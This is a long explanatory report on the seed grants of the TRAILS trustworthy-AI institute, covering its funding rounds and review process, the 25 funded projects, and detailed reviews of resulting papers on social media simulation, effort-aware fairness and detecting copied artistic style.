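# TRAILS seed grants and the research they funded

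## What are the TRAILS seed grants, and how are they awarded?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a research institute run by four American universities: the University of Maryland (UMD), George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its researchers study what leads people to trust artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how the people affected by those systems can help design and govern them. TRAILS started in May 2023 with a $20 million award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses some of this money for seed grants, which are small, short grants for pilot studies by researchers at its own universities. TRAILS expects the teams to use their results to win larger grants elsewhere. Between January 2024 and August 2026, it announced 25 seed grants in four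 rounds, worth about $3.45 million in total.

### The institute and its reasons for a seed programme

TRAILS was one of seven new AI institutes that shared $140 million of federal money in 2023, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its director is Hal Daumé III, a UMD computer scientist, and its deputy director is David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at GW. At the founding, Daumé said the institute hoped to reduce two mistakes. Some people "overtrust" AI and give it tasks it cannot do, while others "undertrust" it and avoid systems that would help them.

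The money comes through one agreement, NSF award 2229885, which runs from June 2023 to the end of May 2028. NSF commits the funds in stages, and the total committed rose from $2.25 million at the start to $17.19 million by September 2025, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal spending records. TRAILS has divided the budget so that no single university gets most of it.

The first seed proposals were due in October 2023, five months after TRAILS was founded. TRAILS's leaders explained why they chose small grants when they named the first winners in *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), published by UMIACS, the UMD computing institute that handles TRAILS's administration. Daumé said AI was changing so fast that the institute needed a way to keep up. Broniatowski wanted a regular way to connect researchers across departments and universities,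 and a chance for teams to build the case for bigger projects. The founding announcement had put a few named professors in charge of the research, but any faculty member at the four universities could apply for a seed grant.

### What the 2023 call required

TRAILS's *Call for Research Funding Proposals* set the terms of the first round. Each proposal had to fit at least one of four research directions:

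- Participatory design, which means building AI together with the people who will use it or feel its effects. TRAILS put particular weight on groups whom developers had previously left out.
- Methods and metrics, meaning new algorithms and measurements that reflect the values of those people and help them understand how a system behaves.
- Sense-making, or how people work out what an AI system does, and how far properties such as reliability, fairness and transparency lead to an appropriate level of trust.
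- Participatory governance, which covers how policymakers in the US and abroad can foster trust in AI and bring more people into decisions about it.

Full-time and part-time faculty from any discipline could apply. The suggested limit for one project was $150,000 in direct costs, which are the project's own expenses. Indirect costs, which a university charges for buildings and administration, did not count towards the limit. A team could spend the money on up to a month of a faculty member's salary, student stipends, wages and tuition, travel, payments to study participants, and materials costing less than $5,000. A typical project would probably be a year of a graduate student's work, supervised by one or two professors.

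TRAILS suggested that projects last 12 months and required the work to take place between 1 January 2024 and 31 July 2025. It would exceed the suggested funding and length only for a good reason, and would extend a project without adding money only in extraordinary circumstances. Teams with longer plans could apply again in a later year, and first-round winners could apply for a renewal.

The proposal was limited to four pages. Applicants had to state their research question, tie it to one of the four directions, describe their methods, and list what they would produce and when. They also had to introduce everyone on the project and declare any conflicts of interest. Teams that crossed universities, schools or disciplines added a plan for working together. In separate documents, every team submitted a budget, a budget justification and a one-page data management plan.

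Winning teams had to send TRAILS a report within a month of finishing, submit at least one publication to a scholarly outlet such as a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and share their findings at events inside and outside the institute. The publication did not have to be accepted. TRAILS called the grants "pilot funds" and required each proposal to include a plan for follow-on funding from outside TRAILS, but teams did not have to win any.

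### Who decides

TRAILS chooses the winners itself. Its research council reviews the proposals, with specialists in the relevant direction reading each one, and brings in outside reviewers only if it needs them. In 2023 TRAILS told applicants that reviewers would consider, among other things:

- how well the project fitted the institute's mission, including the participation of underrepresented groups;
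- whether the method was feasible;
- whether the budget and timeline were realistic;
- whether the team crossed universities, schools or disciplines.

Proposals were due on 7 October 2023, and the council planned to make its decisions on 31 October, just over three weeks later. TRAILS did not announce the winners until 24 January 2024.

Internal review suits small grants because it is cheap and fast, and the reviewers know what the institute wants. But it also means that reviewers judge their colleagues' proposals. Daumé, Broniatowski and Susan Ariel Aaronson, who leads the governance direction, were all on winning teams in the first round. They may well have stayed out of the decisions on their own proposals, but TRAILS did not name the council's members in the call or say when a member must stand aside. It also did not give the number of proposals it received when it announced the four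 rounds, so we can't tell how competitive they were.

For the 2025 round, TRAILS set deadlines of 7 March for optional letters of intent and 4 April for full proposals. It also did more to help applicants by holding office hours, where its leaders answered questions, and it planned to post summaries or recordings of the answers online. It held "collaboration mixers" where researchers from the four universities could meet and plan joint projects, as well as roundtables. These events would have been most useful to people who did not yet know anyone at the other universities, since the competition favours mixed teams.

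A search did not find the 2024 or 2026 calls, and the full text of the 2025 call does not seem to be public. The spending limits, review factors and duties described above are therefore certain only for the first round.

### Four rounds of grants

The totals below come from the institute's announcements. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024) gives the date of the second round, and Ventsias (2026), on UMD's news site, gives the date of the fourth. The averages are calculated from the totals.

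| Announced | Grants | Total | Average per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | 8 | just over $1.5 million | about $188,000 |
| 10 September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
| 22 July 2025 | 7 | just over $750,000 | about $107,000 |
| 5 August 2026 | 5 | just over $515,000 | about $103,000 |
| All rounds | 25 | about $3.45 million | about $138,000 |

The four rounds total about 17% of the $20 million. The rest has to cover everything else TRAILS does, including its staff, postdoctoral researchers, summer academy and policy seminars.

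The first row does not match the call. Eight grants of $150,000 would come to $1.2 million, at least $300,000 less than the announced total. Overhead may explain the gap, because TRAILS capped only direct costs. Adding 25% overhead to eight full-size grants would bring the sum to exactly $1.5 million. TRAILS did not split the total into direct and indirect costs, so this is an inference. Some teams may also have argued successfully for more than the suggested limit.

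If overhead is the explanation, the rounds may not be comparable. TRAILS reported grants of $115,000 to $150,000 for the second round, and TRAILS (2025) reported grants of $50,000 to $150,000 for the third. Both ranges end at the old limit on direct costs, which suggests that they exclude overhead. In that case, the average fell after the first round partly because the later figures left overhead out, and the programme cost more than $3.45 million. The decline from the second round to the third is more reliable, since the smallest grant shrank from $115,000 to $50,000 while the largest stayed the same. For the fourth round, TRAILS reported grants of $40,000 to $160,000, so by then it had either raised the limit or made an exception.

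The table excludes the TRAILS Broader Impact Awards, a separate scheme that resembles the seed grants. In March 2026 TRAILS gave out 11 of these awards, worth up to $25,000 each, according to the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. They pay mostly for workshops, summer camps and training materials, and would add at most $275,000 in funding.

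### How the stated purpose changed

TRAILS has described the aim of the grants differently over time. Its 2023 call listed five aims: to "center voices that have been marginalized and minoritized in mainstream AI", develop trustworthy methods, help people make sense of AI, promote inclusive governance and train new researchers. When TRAILS announced the first winners in January 2024, it still made marginalised communities central to the mission.

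By September 2024 TRAILS listed only four values behind its choice of projects. They matched the aims of the 2023 call but left out the one about marginalised voices. In the same announcement, though, the institute's managing director, Darren Cambridge, still spoke of working with people "whose voices previously went unheard". The aims changed more in July 2025, when TRAILS wanted to encourage "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on "human rights and human flourishing". In August 2026 it presented the new projects as research into how AI can earn public trust.

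TRAILS changed its description of the research directions in the same way. In 2023, participatory design was meant to serve diverse groups, "particularly those who have been previously marginalized". TRAILS's *Research*, its current account of the four directions, gives the aim as creating opportunities "for all Americans" to shape AI and benefit from it. The goals for governance also no longer include the word "inclusiveness".

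TRAILS has given no reason for any of this, and not all of its pages use the newer wording. An undated version of its home page lists "centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI" in the institute's strategy. The projects chosen may have changed less than the language used to describe them. The third round included a study of how young people and families think about AI, and the fourth included a public health curriculum that students will help design. Either project would have fitted the 2023 call.

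### What the public record shows about results

Researchers who publish work from an NSF award must credit the award by number, which is why papers from TRAILS researchers cite award 2229885. They may write that the award supported the work "in part". Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer 2026* (2026), a guide for researchers on a different NSF award, contains the standard wording.

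A citation of NSF award number 2229885 is good evidence that TRAILS supported a paper, but it doesn't show which seed grant paid for the work, or whether one did, because the number covers the whole institute. A professor might cite it for a study on a seed grant, and a postdoctoral researcher on the institute's payroll might cite it for something unrelated. A search for the number in NSF's public repository would return both kinds of paper. Linking a paper to a particular grant takes further evidence, ideally a statement by the researchers or their university. Without one, a paper whose authors, subject and date all match a funded project probably came from it.

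The reports that teams must submit to TRAILS would settle many of these cases. Every first-round team should have submitted one by the end of August 2025, unless TRAILS extended its project. No report from any round appears to be public, nor does a list of outputs by grant.

TRAILS has posted abstracts of several first-round projects for students applying to its summer research programme, but these describe the teams' plans and contain no results. TRAILS's *Trustworthy AI Resources* also links to a library of its researchers' papers in Zotero, a reference manager. One entry that seems to come from this library, for Aaronson's *How to Regulate AI* (2023), has labels for its topic and apparently for its university, but none for a funding source. This is weak evidence about the rest of the library, because the article came out before the first seed grants.

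One of the Broader Impact Awards went to Katie Shilton, who leads TRAILS's participatory design research, and María Isabel Magaña, also of UMD. They will develop measures of success for participatory AI projects, apply them to projects in TRAILS's own database and to others from NSF's AI institutes, and publish case studies. Both have a stake in the outcome because they were on winning seed grant teams, Magaña in the third round and Shilton in the fourth.

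## Which projects were funded?

The 25 grants cover subjects as different as stop-smoking chatbots, copyright law and delivery drones. The table lists them as UMIACS and TRAILS announced them. Rounds 1 and 2 date from 2024, round 3 from 2025 and round 4 from 2026.

| Round | Investigators | Universities | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park, Szajnfarber, Kacorri | GW, UMD | Robots to support families of autistic children |
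| 1 | Feizi, Brauneis | UMD, GW | Copyright and AI image generators |
| 1 | Peng, Gao, Jung | UMD, Cornell | Small robots that convey nonverbal cues between blind and sighted people |
| 1 | Carpuat, Gao | UMD | How users judge machine translations |
| 1 | Daumé, Huang, Jelveh, Braman | UMD, GW | "Effort-aware" measures of fairness |
| 1 | Abroms, Broniatowski | GW | Chatbots to help people stop smoking |
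| 1 | Aviv, Mazurek | GW, UMD | How users understand warnings about AI bias |
| 1 | Aaronson, Broniatowski | GW | Database of AI research for policymakers |
| 2 | Reyna, Broniatowski | Cornell, GW | Trust in AI health misinformation |
| 2 | Wei, Huang | GW, UMD | Safer self-driving vehicles |
| 2 | James, Van Tassell, Riggs, Mack, Liu, Ai | Morgan State, UMD | AI feedback for teachers of music, art and physical education |
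| 2 | Ciampaglia, Gralla, Broniatowski | UMD, GW | Social media in crises |
| 2 | Watkins, Lippert, Szajnfarber | GW | Toolkit for university LLM projects |
| 3 | Aviv, Tolsdorf, Mazurek | GW, UMD | Tools for auditing LLMs |
| 3 | Erete, Rabaan, Clegg, Fredericks | UMD, Morgan State | AI literacy among young people and families |
| 3 | Boyd-Graber, Iyyer | UMD | Harder questions about images and video |
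| 3 | Domingo, Magaña Arango, Schulhoff, Greene | UMD | Public red teaming |
| 3 | Szajnfarber | GW | Layered AI governance |
| 3 | Reyna, Edelson, Brauneis | Cornell, GW | How jurors judge similarity in copyright cases |
| 3 | Gralla, Hwa | GW | LLMs and wildfire evacuation |
| 4 | Broniatowski, Reyna | GW, Cornell | Rebuilding trust after AI failures |
| 4 | Butler, Kumar, Blake | Morgan State, UMD | Public health training in AI |
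| 4 | Mendelsohn, Vaughn | UMD | How people express trust in AI |
| 4 | Wu, Wei | GW | Safer autonomous drones |
| 4 | Dunne, Shilton, Khisro | GW, UMD | AI in local government |

The announcements describe what the teams planned to do. Of the 2024 grants on social media, health misinformation and self-driving vehicles, only the social media grant has a clearly matching paper. A search of preprints found no paper from the health misinformation project and none on driving that credits TRAILS. The five projects from August 2026 are too recent to have results.

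### Information in emergencies

Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia of UMD and Erica Gralla and David Broniatowski of GW won a 2024 grant to study social media during disasters and pandemics. They proposed a computer simulation that would compare platforms by the algorithm that chooses which posts users see and by the platform's architecture, meaning who can connect to whom and how posts travel between them.

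A simulation of this kind appeared in May 2026 in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski et al., 2026). All three grant holders are among its authors, who credit TRAILS and award 2229885 for part of their support, alongside other funders such as the Knight Foundation. They don't name the seed grant, but the people and subject match so closely that it very likely paid for some of the work.

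The model has 10,000 accounts and runs for 10,000 steps. At each step, one randomly chosen account becomes active and has a 45% chance of posting a new message. Otherwise, it may look through its feed of ten messages and share one that meets its own standard of quality. It also likes one message. Each message has a quality score from −1 (misleading) to +1 (informative and factual).

The researchers built simplified versions of Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. In the Reddit version, users post in groups and see only posts from their own groups. The Facebook version combines friends, groups and pages, and the Twitter version links people to their followers. In the TikTok version, every message can go to everyone. The researchers ran each version with two algorithms, one that puts the newest messages first and one that puts the most shared first.

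| Platform | Messages that anyone saw: newest first | Messages that anyone saw: most shared first | Average quality of what users saw: newest first | Average quality of what users saw: most shared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking by popularity had no effect on quality on Reddit, raised it a little on Facebook and Twitter, and lowered it sharply on TikTok. The researchers think it helped on Facebook and Twitter because a message had to pass through a chain of users who shared only what met their standards, so popular messages tended to be better. On TikTok, a few early messages filled everyone's feed and crowded out later ones, though the early messages weren't especially bad. Average quality in the ten TikTok runs ranged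 from −0.24 to +0.44, so whether users saw good or bad information depended on chance.

Saeed and colleagues conclude that changing a platform's architecture may improve information more than changing its algorithm. They apply this to Bluesky, a social network that is trying out a marketplace of algorithms. Based on their results, offering a choice of algorithms may be unnecessary on a platform like Reddit and not enough on one like TikTok.

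The Reddit result is weaker than it looks, though. The simulated Reddit had only 2,000 links between its 10,000 users and their groups, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group. No message reached more than seven people. An algorithm has little to rank when feeds are this empty, and that alone might explain why it had no effect. The simulated Twitter had more than a thousand times as many links, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a platform's structure from the effect of having more links.

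The researchers warn that they tested only two algorithms and left out moderators. Their model also doesn't include a disaster or pandemic, although crises were the subject of the grant. The team built the kind of simulator it promised, but in this paper it did not test how well platforms spread urgent information.

Gralla's second grant, with Rebecca Hwa of GW, funds a study that uses data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to examine how people decided to evacuate based on news reports, social networks and government updates. LLMs can extract safety information from such sources during a disaster, and the team wants to measure how trustworthy the results are and improve them.

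### Cars and drones

Peng Wei of GW and Furong Huang of UMD planned to work with a Federal Highway Administration laboratory on self-driving vehicles. They would use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to develop driving systems that could handle varying traffic and drivers who take their hands off the wheel. The systems would combine language with images, and according to UMIACS, they expected this to make drivers and passengers trust the systems more.

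Wei co-wrote a paper on a very similar subject, but it probably did not come from the grant. In that paper, *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to copy expert driving, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following selected rules from the UK's Highway Code. On recorded data from a driving simulator, the model's pass rate on rule checks rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The largest improvement was in giving way to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The best retrained version always slowed down when it had to give way, whereas the model that only copied experts never did.

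Huang is not an author of this paper, however. Three of the five authors work at the University of Surrey in England, and the only funder they acknowledge is a British research council.

In 2026 Wei and Nan Wu of GW won a grant, Wei's second, for research on drones that make deliveries in cities. A drone carries little computing power, so a large AI model may respond too slowly to avoid an obstacle. The team will develop smaller models that interpret images and language, then test them in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. Wu said that a late answer from a chatbot is "inconvenient" but a late decision by a drone can be dangerous, according to TRAILS's *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, an article from the student newspaper The GW Hatchet.

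### How people judge AI

Valerie Reyna, a Cornell psychologist, and Broniatowski have won two grants together to study how people respond when AI gets things wrong. Chatbots can give personal advice to any number of people, but researchers know little about how people judge that advice when it is false. With the first grant, in 2024, Reyna and Broniatowski planned to combine behavioural and computational methods to compare people's trust in health information from AI and from humans.

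Their 2026 project draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They will study how people's values affect their views of an AI failure, including whom they hold responsible. They will also test whether an explanation that suits someone's worldview rebuilds trust better than technical detail. This continues their earlier work on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people rely more on the general meaning of information than on its exact details. Saeed and colleagues based their simulated users' decisions on the same theory.

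If the tailored explanations work, companies could use them to restore trust in a system without fixing it. That would add to the "overtrust" that Daumé wanted TRAILS to reduce. The study will be more useful if it also measures whether people's trust matches the system's reliability.

Julia Mendelsohn and Charlotte Vaughn of UMD will use software to analyse written answers to open-ended survey questions, looking for patterns in how people express confidence, uncertainty and concern about AI. They hope to produce new ways to measure public trust across different communities. A written answer can show, for example, that someone trusts a chatbot with a recipe but not with a diagnosis, which a single rating would not show.

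### Finding the weaknesses of AI models

In two of the 2025 projects, people help test AI. Jordan Boyd-Graber and Mohit Iyyer of UMD are working on multimodal question answering, in which a model answers questions about images or video as well as text. Many existing tests are artificial or let models score well by using shortcuts instead of the skill being tested. The team planned to collect difficult examples online, give them to both skilled people and current models, and compare the answers to identify which skills the models lack. The examples might include questions about images or videos of everyday items, according to Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*.

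The other project is on public red teaming, which means inviting people to find a model's faults. Lovely-Frances Domingo, María Isabel Magaña Arango, Sander Schulhoff and Daniel Greene planned competitions to look for security weaknesses, biases and other problems. The competitions would produce reports of faults, but the team mainly wanted to know how social and situational factors affect participants' trust in AI, and whether trying to break a model changes how much someone trusts it. People who volunteer for such a contest may differ from the general public, so the results might not apply widely.

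### Teaching people to work with AI

Ryan Watkins, David Lippert and Zoe Szajnfarber of GW designed their 2024 project for students and faculty who build tools with LLMs but have little background in computer science, such as a team making a chatbot for a history course. The researchers planned to study how such teams work, then write a planning guide and toolkit based on established guidance for trustworthy AI, including NIST's.

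For the 2025 project on AI literacy, Sheena Erete, Hawra Rabaan and Tamara Clegg of UMD and Afiya Fredericks of Morgan State planned a participatory design study with young people, parents and educators. They planned to ask what each community means by AI literacy and how it sees AI, and to use the answers to work out what technology and teaching a long-term programme would need.

Robin Butler and Vishnu Kumar of Morgan State and Hassanatu Blake of UMD will take a similar approach to professional training. They are developing a four-course Certificate in Responsible Public Health AI, which students will help design with faculty and public health professionals. The team will also study how this kind of learning affects students' AI literacy and trust. TRAILS did not say whether the study will have a comparison group. Without one, it will be hard to separate the effect of helping to design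 the courses from the effect of taking them.

### Governing AI

Szajnfarber's 2025 grant is the only one with a single investigator. The project starts from the observation that many plans for governing AI concentrate on the model or its data, while older industries spread responsibility over several layers, with different rules for different risks and organisations. In aviation, for example, aircraft makers, airlines and pilots must meet separate requirements. Szajnfarber planned to map the safety arrangements in a sample of such industries and use systems engineering to adapt them to AI.

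Joseph Dunne of GW and Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro of UMD will study local AI governance. Officials often have broad principles for AI but must decide what these mean for a particular purchase or service. The team will use case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to examine how officials define trustworthy AI, whether they involve the public in decisions and who is accountable for mistakes. It plans to write practical guidance for cities and counties across the country. According to TRAILS, Dunne said the D.C. government had agreed to take part before TRAILS approved the proposal. Access to officials can be a major obstacle in such research.

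### Who received the grants

Fifteen of the 25 teams include researchers from more than one university. The table counts each grant once for every university on its team.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| More than one university | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GW | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| UMD | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Cornell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
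| Morgan State | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No team has members from three universities. Eight of the 15 joint teams combine researchers from GW and UMD, and all three of Morgan State's grants are shared with UMD. Without application numbers, it is impossible to say whether Morgan State's researchers applied less often or were less successful.

The announcements name 52 people, and ten of them have more than one grant. Broniatowski has five, while Reyna and Szajnfarber have three each. Adam Aviv, Robert Brauneis, Ge Gao, Gralla, Huang, Michelle Mazurek and Wei have two each. TRAILS did not announce how much each team received, so the number of grants a person has is only a rough guide to their share of the money.

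Some of these people also run the institute. TRAILS's *People* page lists seven researchers as principal investigators or campus leads, and five of them have won seed grants: Broniatowski, Reyna, Daumé, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Shilton. Together they are on eight of the 25 teams. The two who have not won grants are Tom Goldstein of UMD and Virginia Byrne, who leads TRAILS at Morgan State. Byrne is the only reviewer UMIACS named when it announced the first round.

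TRAILS did not include a recusal rule for reviewers in its 2023 call, which makes this overlap matter more, but there is no public evidence that anyone judged their own proposal.

There are also good reasons for the same names to recur. The leaders of a small research institute are usually among its most active researchers, and barring them would exclude some of the people best placed to do the work. Some repeat grants continue earlier work, as the call allowed. Aviv and Mazurek's second grant builds on earlier research that TRAILS supported, and Reyna and Broniatowski's 2026 project resembles their 2024 project. Three of Broniatowski's five grants are with researchers at other universities, the kind of collaboration the programme was meant to encourage.

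The share of funded teams that included a winner from an earlier round has also fallen, from four of five in the second round to four of seven in the third and two of five in the fourth.

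## What came of the grants on fairness and copyright?

Two of the eight grants from January 2024 led to papers at major AI conferences. One team developed a measure of fairness that accounts for people's effort, and the other built a tool for detecting when an image generator copies an artist's style. A 2025 grant continues the copyright research with experiments on how jurors compare works.

### Fairness and effort

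Lenders and courts use AI models to estimate risks, such as the chance that a borrower will miss a payment or that a defendant will commit another crime. Computer scientists usually check these models for one of two kinds of fairness. Group fairness means that some statistic, such as the average risk score or the error rate, is equal across races, sexes or age groups. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar scores.

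Neither takes account of how people reached their present position. *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that two applicants may have identical CVs although one had to work much harder. Earlier researchers had defined effort as how much a person would need to change to get a better decision. Nguyen and colleagues object that this amount depends on the model and means nothing for someone who already has a good outcome. They wanted to measure the effort a person has already made.

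Their definition comes from a philosophical account of effort as a force that works against resistance. In physics, force equals mass times acceleration, so they define effort as inertia times acceleration. Inertia is disadvantage outside a person's control, such as growing up in poverty. Acceleration is how the person's income or arrest record has changed over time. If two people improve equally, the one who started with more disadvantage gets more credit.

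The researchers illustrate acceleration with a person who earns $60,000, $90,000 and $100,000 in three successive years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $60,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 | |
| Change in yearly income | | +$30,000 | +$10,000 | −$20,000 |
| Total earned so far | $60,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | |
| Change in total | | +$90,000 | +$100,000 | +$10,000 |

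Acceleration calculated from yearly income is negative because the second rise was smaller than the first. That would imply negative effort from someone whose income kept growing, so Nguyen and colleagues use the running total, which gives a positive result.

As a side effect, this solution ignores the earlier rise of $30,000, because the acceleration of the total is the latest rise in yearly income. In the researchers' real data, which cover four years, the average acceleration is half the difference between fourth-year and second-year income, so first-year income has no effect. A household that went from $20,000 to $60,000 after one year and stayed there would get the same acceleration as one that had earned $60,000 throughout.

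### The two fairness conditions

To add effort to individual fairness, Nguyen and colleagues change the definition of similar people. The distance between persons i and j is:

d(i, j) = √( α[E(i) − E(j)]² + (1 − α)[S(i) − S(j)]² )

Here E is a person's effort score, and S is a score based on their total income or arrests over the period. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort counts compared with the total. A model is fair if, for every pair, the difference between their risk scores, D(i, j), is no larger than the distance between them:

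D(i, j) ≤ d(i, j)

In other words, the model may treat two people differently only as far as their efforts and totals differ.

The condition for groups is:

Ŷ ⊥ G | E

Ŷ is the model's prediction, G is the group and E is effort. Under this condition, the prediction must not depend on race, sex or age group among people who have made the same effort.

### What the experiment tested

In January 2025 the team ran an experiment to test whether people care about trajectories when they judge fairness. It registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, then recruited 149 US residents with university degrees through Prolific, a website for online studies. About half judged defendants by their yearly arrests, and the rest judged households by their yearly income.

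Participants saw graphs covering four years and compared one person or household with four others, which had a similar or opposite trajectory and a similar or different total. They did this for three sets of graphs. For each pair, they rated the difference in trajectory, the difference in total and the overall difference. They also gave each person or household a "fair" risk score. The table shows how closely their judgements followed trajectory and total, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

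| Judgement | Data | Correlation with trajectory | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall difference | Arrests | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Overall difference | Income | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Difference in risk scores | Arrests | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Difference in risk scores | Income | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trajectory had the stronger relationship in all four cases, and the gaps were statistically significant. Participants' explanations support this result. About 42% of the usable explanations for risk scores mentioned only the trajectory, while 21% of those about arrests and 16% of those about income mentioned only the total.

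The results for risk scores are much weaker. Trajectory and total together explained 66% of the variation in overall difference for arrests and 78% for income, but only 15% and 20% of the variation in risk scores. The study's design may have strengthened the results for overall difference. Participants rated trajectory and total just before overall difference, on the same scale, which could have encouraged them to base the last rating on the other two. This would raise both correlations, so it does not by itself explain why the one for trajectory was stronger. But the graphs compared rising lines with falling ones, and a subtler difference in trend might have mattered less.

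A more important limitation is that the experiment left out inertia. Participants learned nothing about anyone's childhood or disadvantages, so the results support only half of the formula. They also don't show that people saw a good trajectory as effort. Someone might give a defendant with falling arrests a lower risk score because the trend predicts fewer crimes, not because the defendant deserves credit.

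*How to Make Critical Decision-Making Systems Fairer and Build Trust in AI* (Robinson, 2024), an article from UMD's College of Information, describes a more direct test that the team had originally planned. Participants would see pairs of defendants on whom the new measure and a conventional one disagreed, and say which defendant had made the greater effort. Another group would rank AI models by fairness. Neither study is in the paper. Daumé also told Robinson that people who had been through the criminal justice system might see fairness differently from judges, but a sample of graduates from an online platform can't show whether they do.

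### Trying the measure on real data

Nguyen and colleagues then used the measure to audit several simple models they had built. They needed an inertia value for each person, but their data did not include childhood poverty, so they used race as what they call an "imperfect proxy". They divided the child poverty rate for each racial group by the highest rate, which was 39% for Black children. This gives every Black person an inertia of 1 and, because the rate for White children was 13%, every White person an inertia of 0.33. They also rescaled acceleration to between 0 and 1 so that nobody could have negative effort.

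Race greatly affects the resulting scores. By the paper's formula, a White household whose income grows by $20,000 a year gets the same effort score, 0.29, as a Black household whose income shrinks by about $9,000 a year. No White household can score above 0.33, however poor its members were as children, so a comparison of races above that level leaves White people out. A lender that used the measure in this form would be scoring effort partly by race. Individual records of childhood poverty would avoid this, and the researchers call for more such data.

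The income audit covered 704 households that had answered a Federal Reserve survey every year from 2019 to 2022. The models predicted whether a household had carried an unpaid credit card balance in the past year. On individual fairness, where 1 means that no pair breaks the condition, three standard prediction methods scored 0.91 (random forest), 0.88 (logistic regression) and 0.80 (XGBoost). A model that gave everyone the same risk score would get a perfect 1, so these scores mean little without accuracy. Logistic regression predicted correctly for 72% of households, compared with 66% for the random forest and 64% for XGBoost.

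The group audit is better evidence that the measure is useful. Overall, the random forest and XGBoost were both almost perfectly equal between men and women. Among people with higher effort scores, though, the random forest was one of the least equal models, and XGBoost was the most equal at the highest level. An auditor who cared about equality between the sexes might therefore prefer XGBoost, but would have no reason to based on the usual test alone. The groups may be small, since a group needed only ten members at an effort level to be counted.

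An audit of Maryland arrest data, which the team may not publish, had a similar result. A decision tree looked slightly more equal between the sexes overall, but another model, LightGBM, did better at most of the higher effort levels.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. The first is that their measure compares people who have made similar efforts but does not require that greater effort lead to a better outcome. A model could penalise effort and still meet the group condition, as long as it penalised every group equally. The second is "fairwashing", in which a company could make an unfair model look fair by choosing convenient years for acceleration or a convenient stand-in for disadvantage. The researchers also describe the comparison with force as a metaphor, not an exact translation.

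Nguyen and colleagues published the paper in October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. All four grant holders are authors. Its acknowledgments list partial support from TRAILS and award 2229885, and from a National Institute of Justice fellowship. TRAILS lists a funded project called "Effort-aware Fairness" whose summary shares whole phrases with the paper's. The link between the grant and the paper is about as firm as it could be without a direct statement. According to that summary, the project would also develop new algorithms to achieve effort-aware fairness over the long term. The paper contains the measure and the audits, but no such algorithm.

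### Copyright and artistic style

US copyright law protects particular works, not an artist's style as such. A painter may paint a new scene in another artist's style, as long as the result is not too close to an existing work. Courts judge this with a test of "substantial similarity", which considers both the separate elements of the works and their overall look and feel.

Legal scholars disagree about whether style should stay unprotected. Some argue that a distinctive combination of choices could qualify for protection even if the individual choices could not. Courts already protect characters such as James Bond, who develop over several stories rather than in a single work. Congress has also extended copyright when machines made copying cheap, as Moayeri and colleagues explain in their history of the law. It added paintings in 1870, after colour printing improved, and sound recordings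 in 1971. Whether to extend protection is again in question because image generators can imitate in minutes what would take a skilled forger weeks.

The grant to Soheil Feizi, a UMD computer scientist, and Robert Brauneis, a GW law professor, led to ArtSavant, a tool that Moayeri, Basu and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (April 2024). The researchers ask whether artists have identifiable styles and whether image generators reproduce them, but take no position on whether the law should protect style.

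They began by asking the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 of Van Gogh's works by title. It rarely produced anything close to the original painting, but the images often looked like Van Gogh's. Comparing images one by one would miss this kind of copying, so ArtSavant compares whole sets. The researchers argue that an artist has a unique style if a program can consistently tell the artist's works from those of hundreds of others. If the program also attributes a set of generated images to that artist, the generator may have copied the style.

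ArtSavant's reference collection contains about 91,000 works by 372 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection. The tool has two methods, one for each side of the substantial similarity test.

DeepMatch is a small neural network that predicts the most likely artist for each image from its overall look, using features from CLIP, a model that links images and text. It attributes a set of images to an artist if it predicts that artist for at least half of them. On real works that were not in its training data, DeepMatch was right about 72.8% of individual images and recognised 89.3% of the artists. Most of the artists it missed had styles very close to another artist's.

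TagMatch labels each image with terms from a list of 260, covering features such as colour, brushwork and subject, then looks for combinations that few other artists use. For example, it found "repetitive composition, buildings, dark brown colors" in 14 real works by Canaletto and 31 generated imitations, a combination not common in any other artist's work. TagMatch picked the right artist only 61.6% of the time, but a judge or jury could read the terms behind each match and check them against the images.

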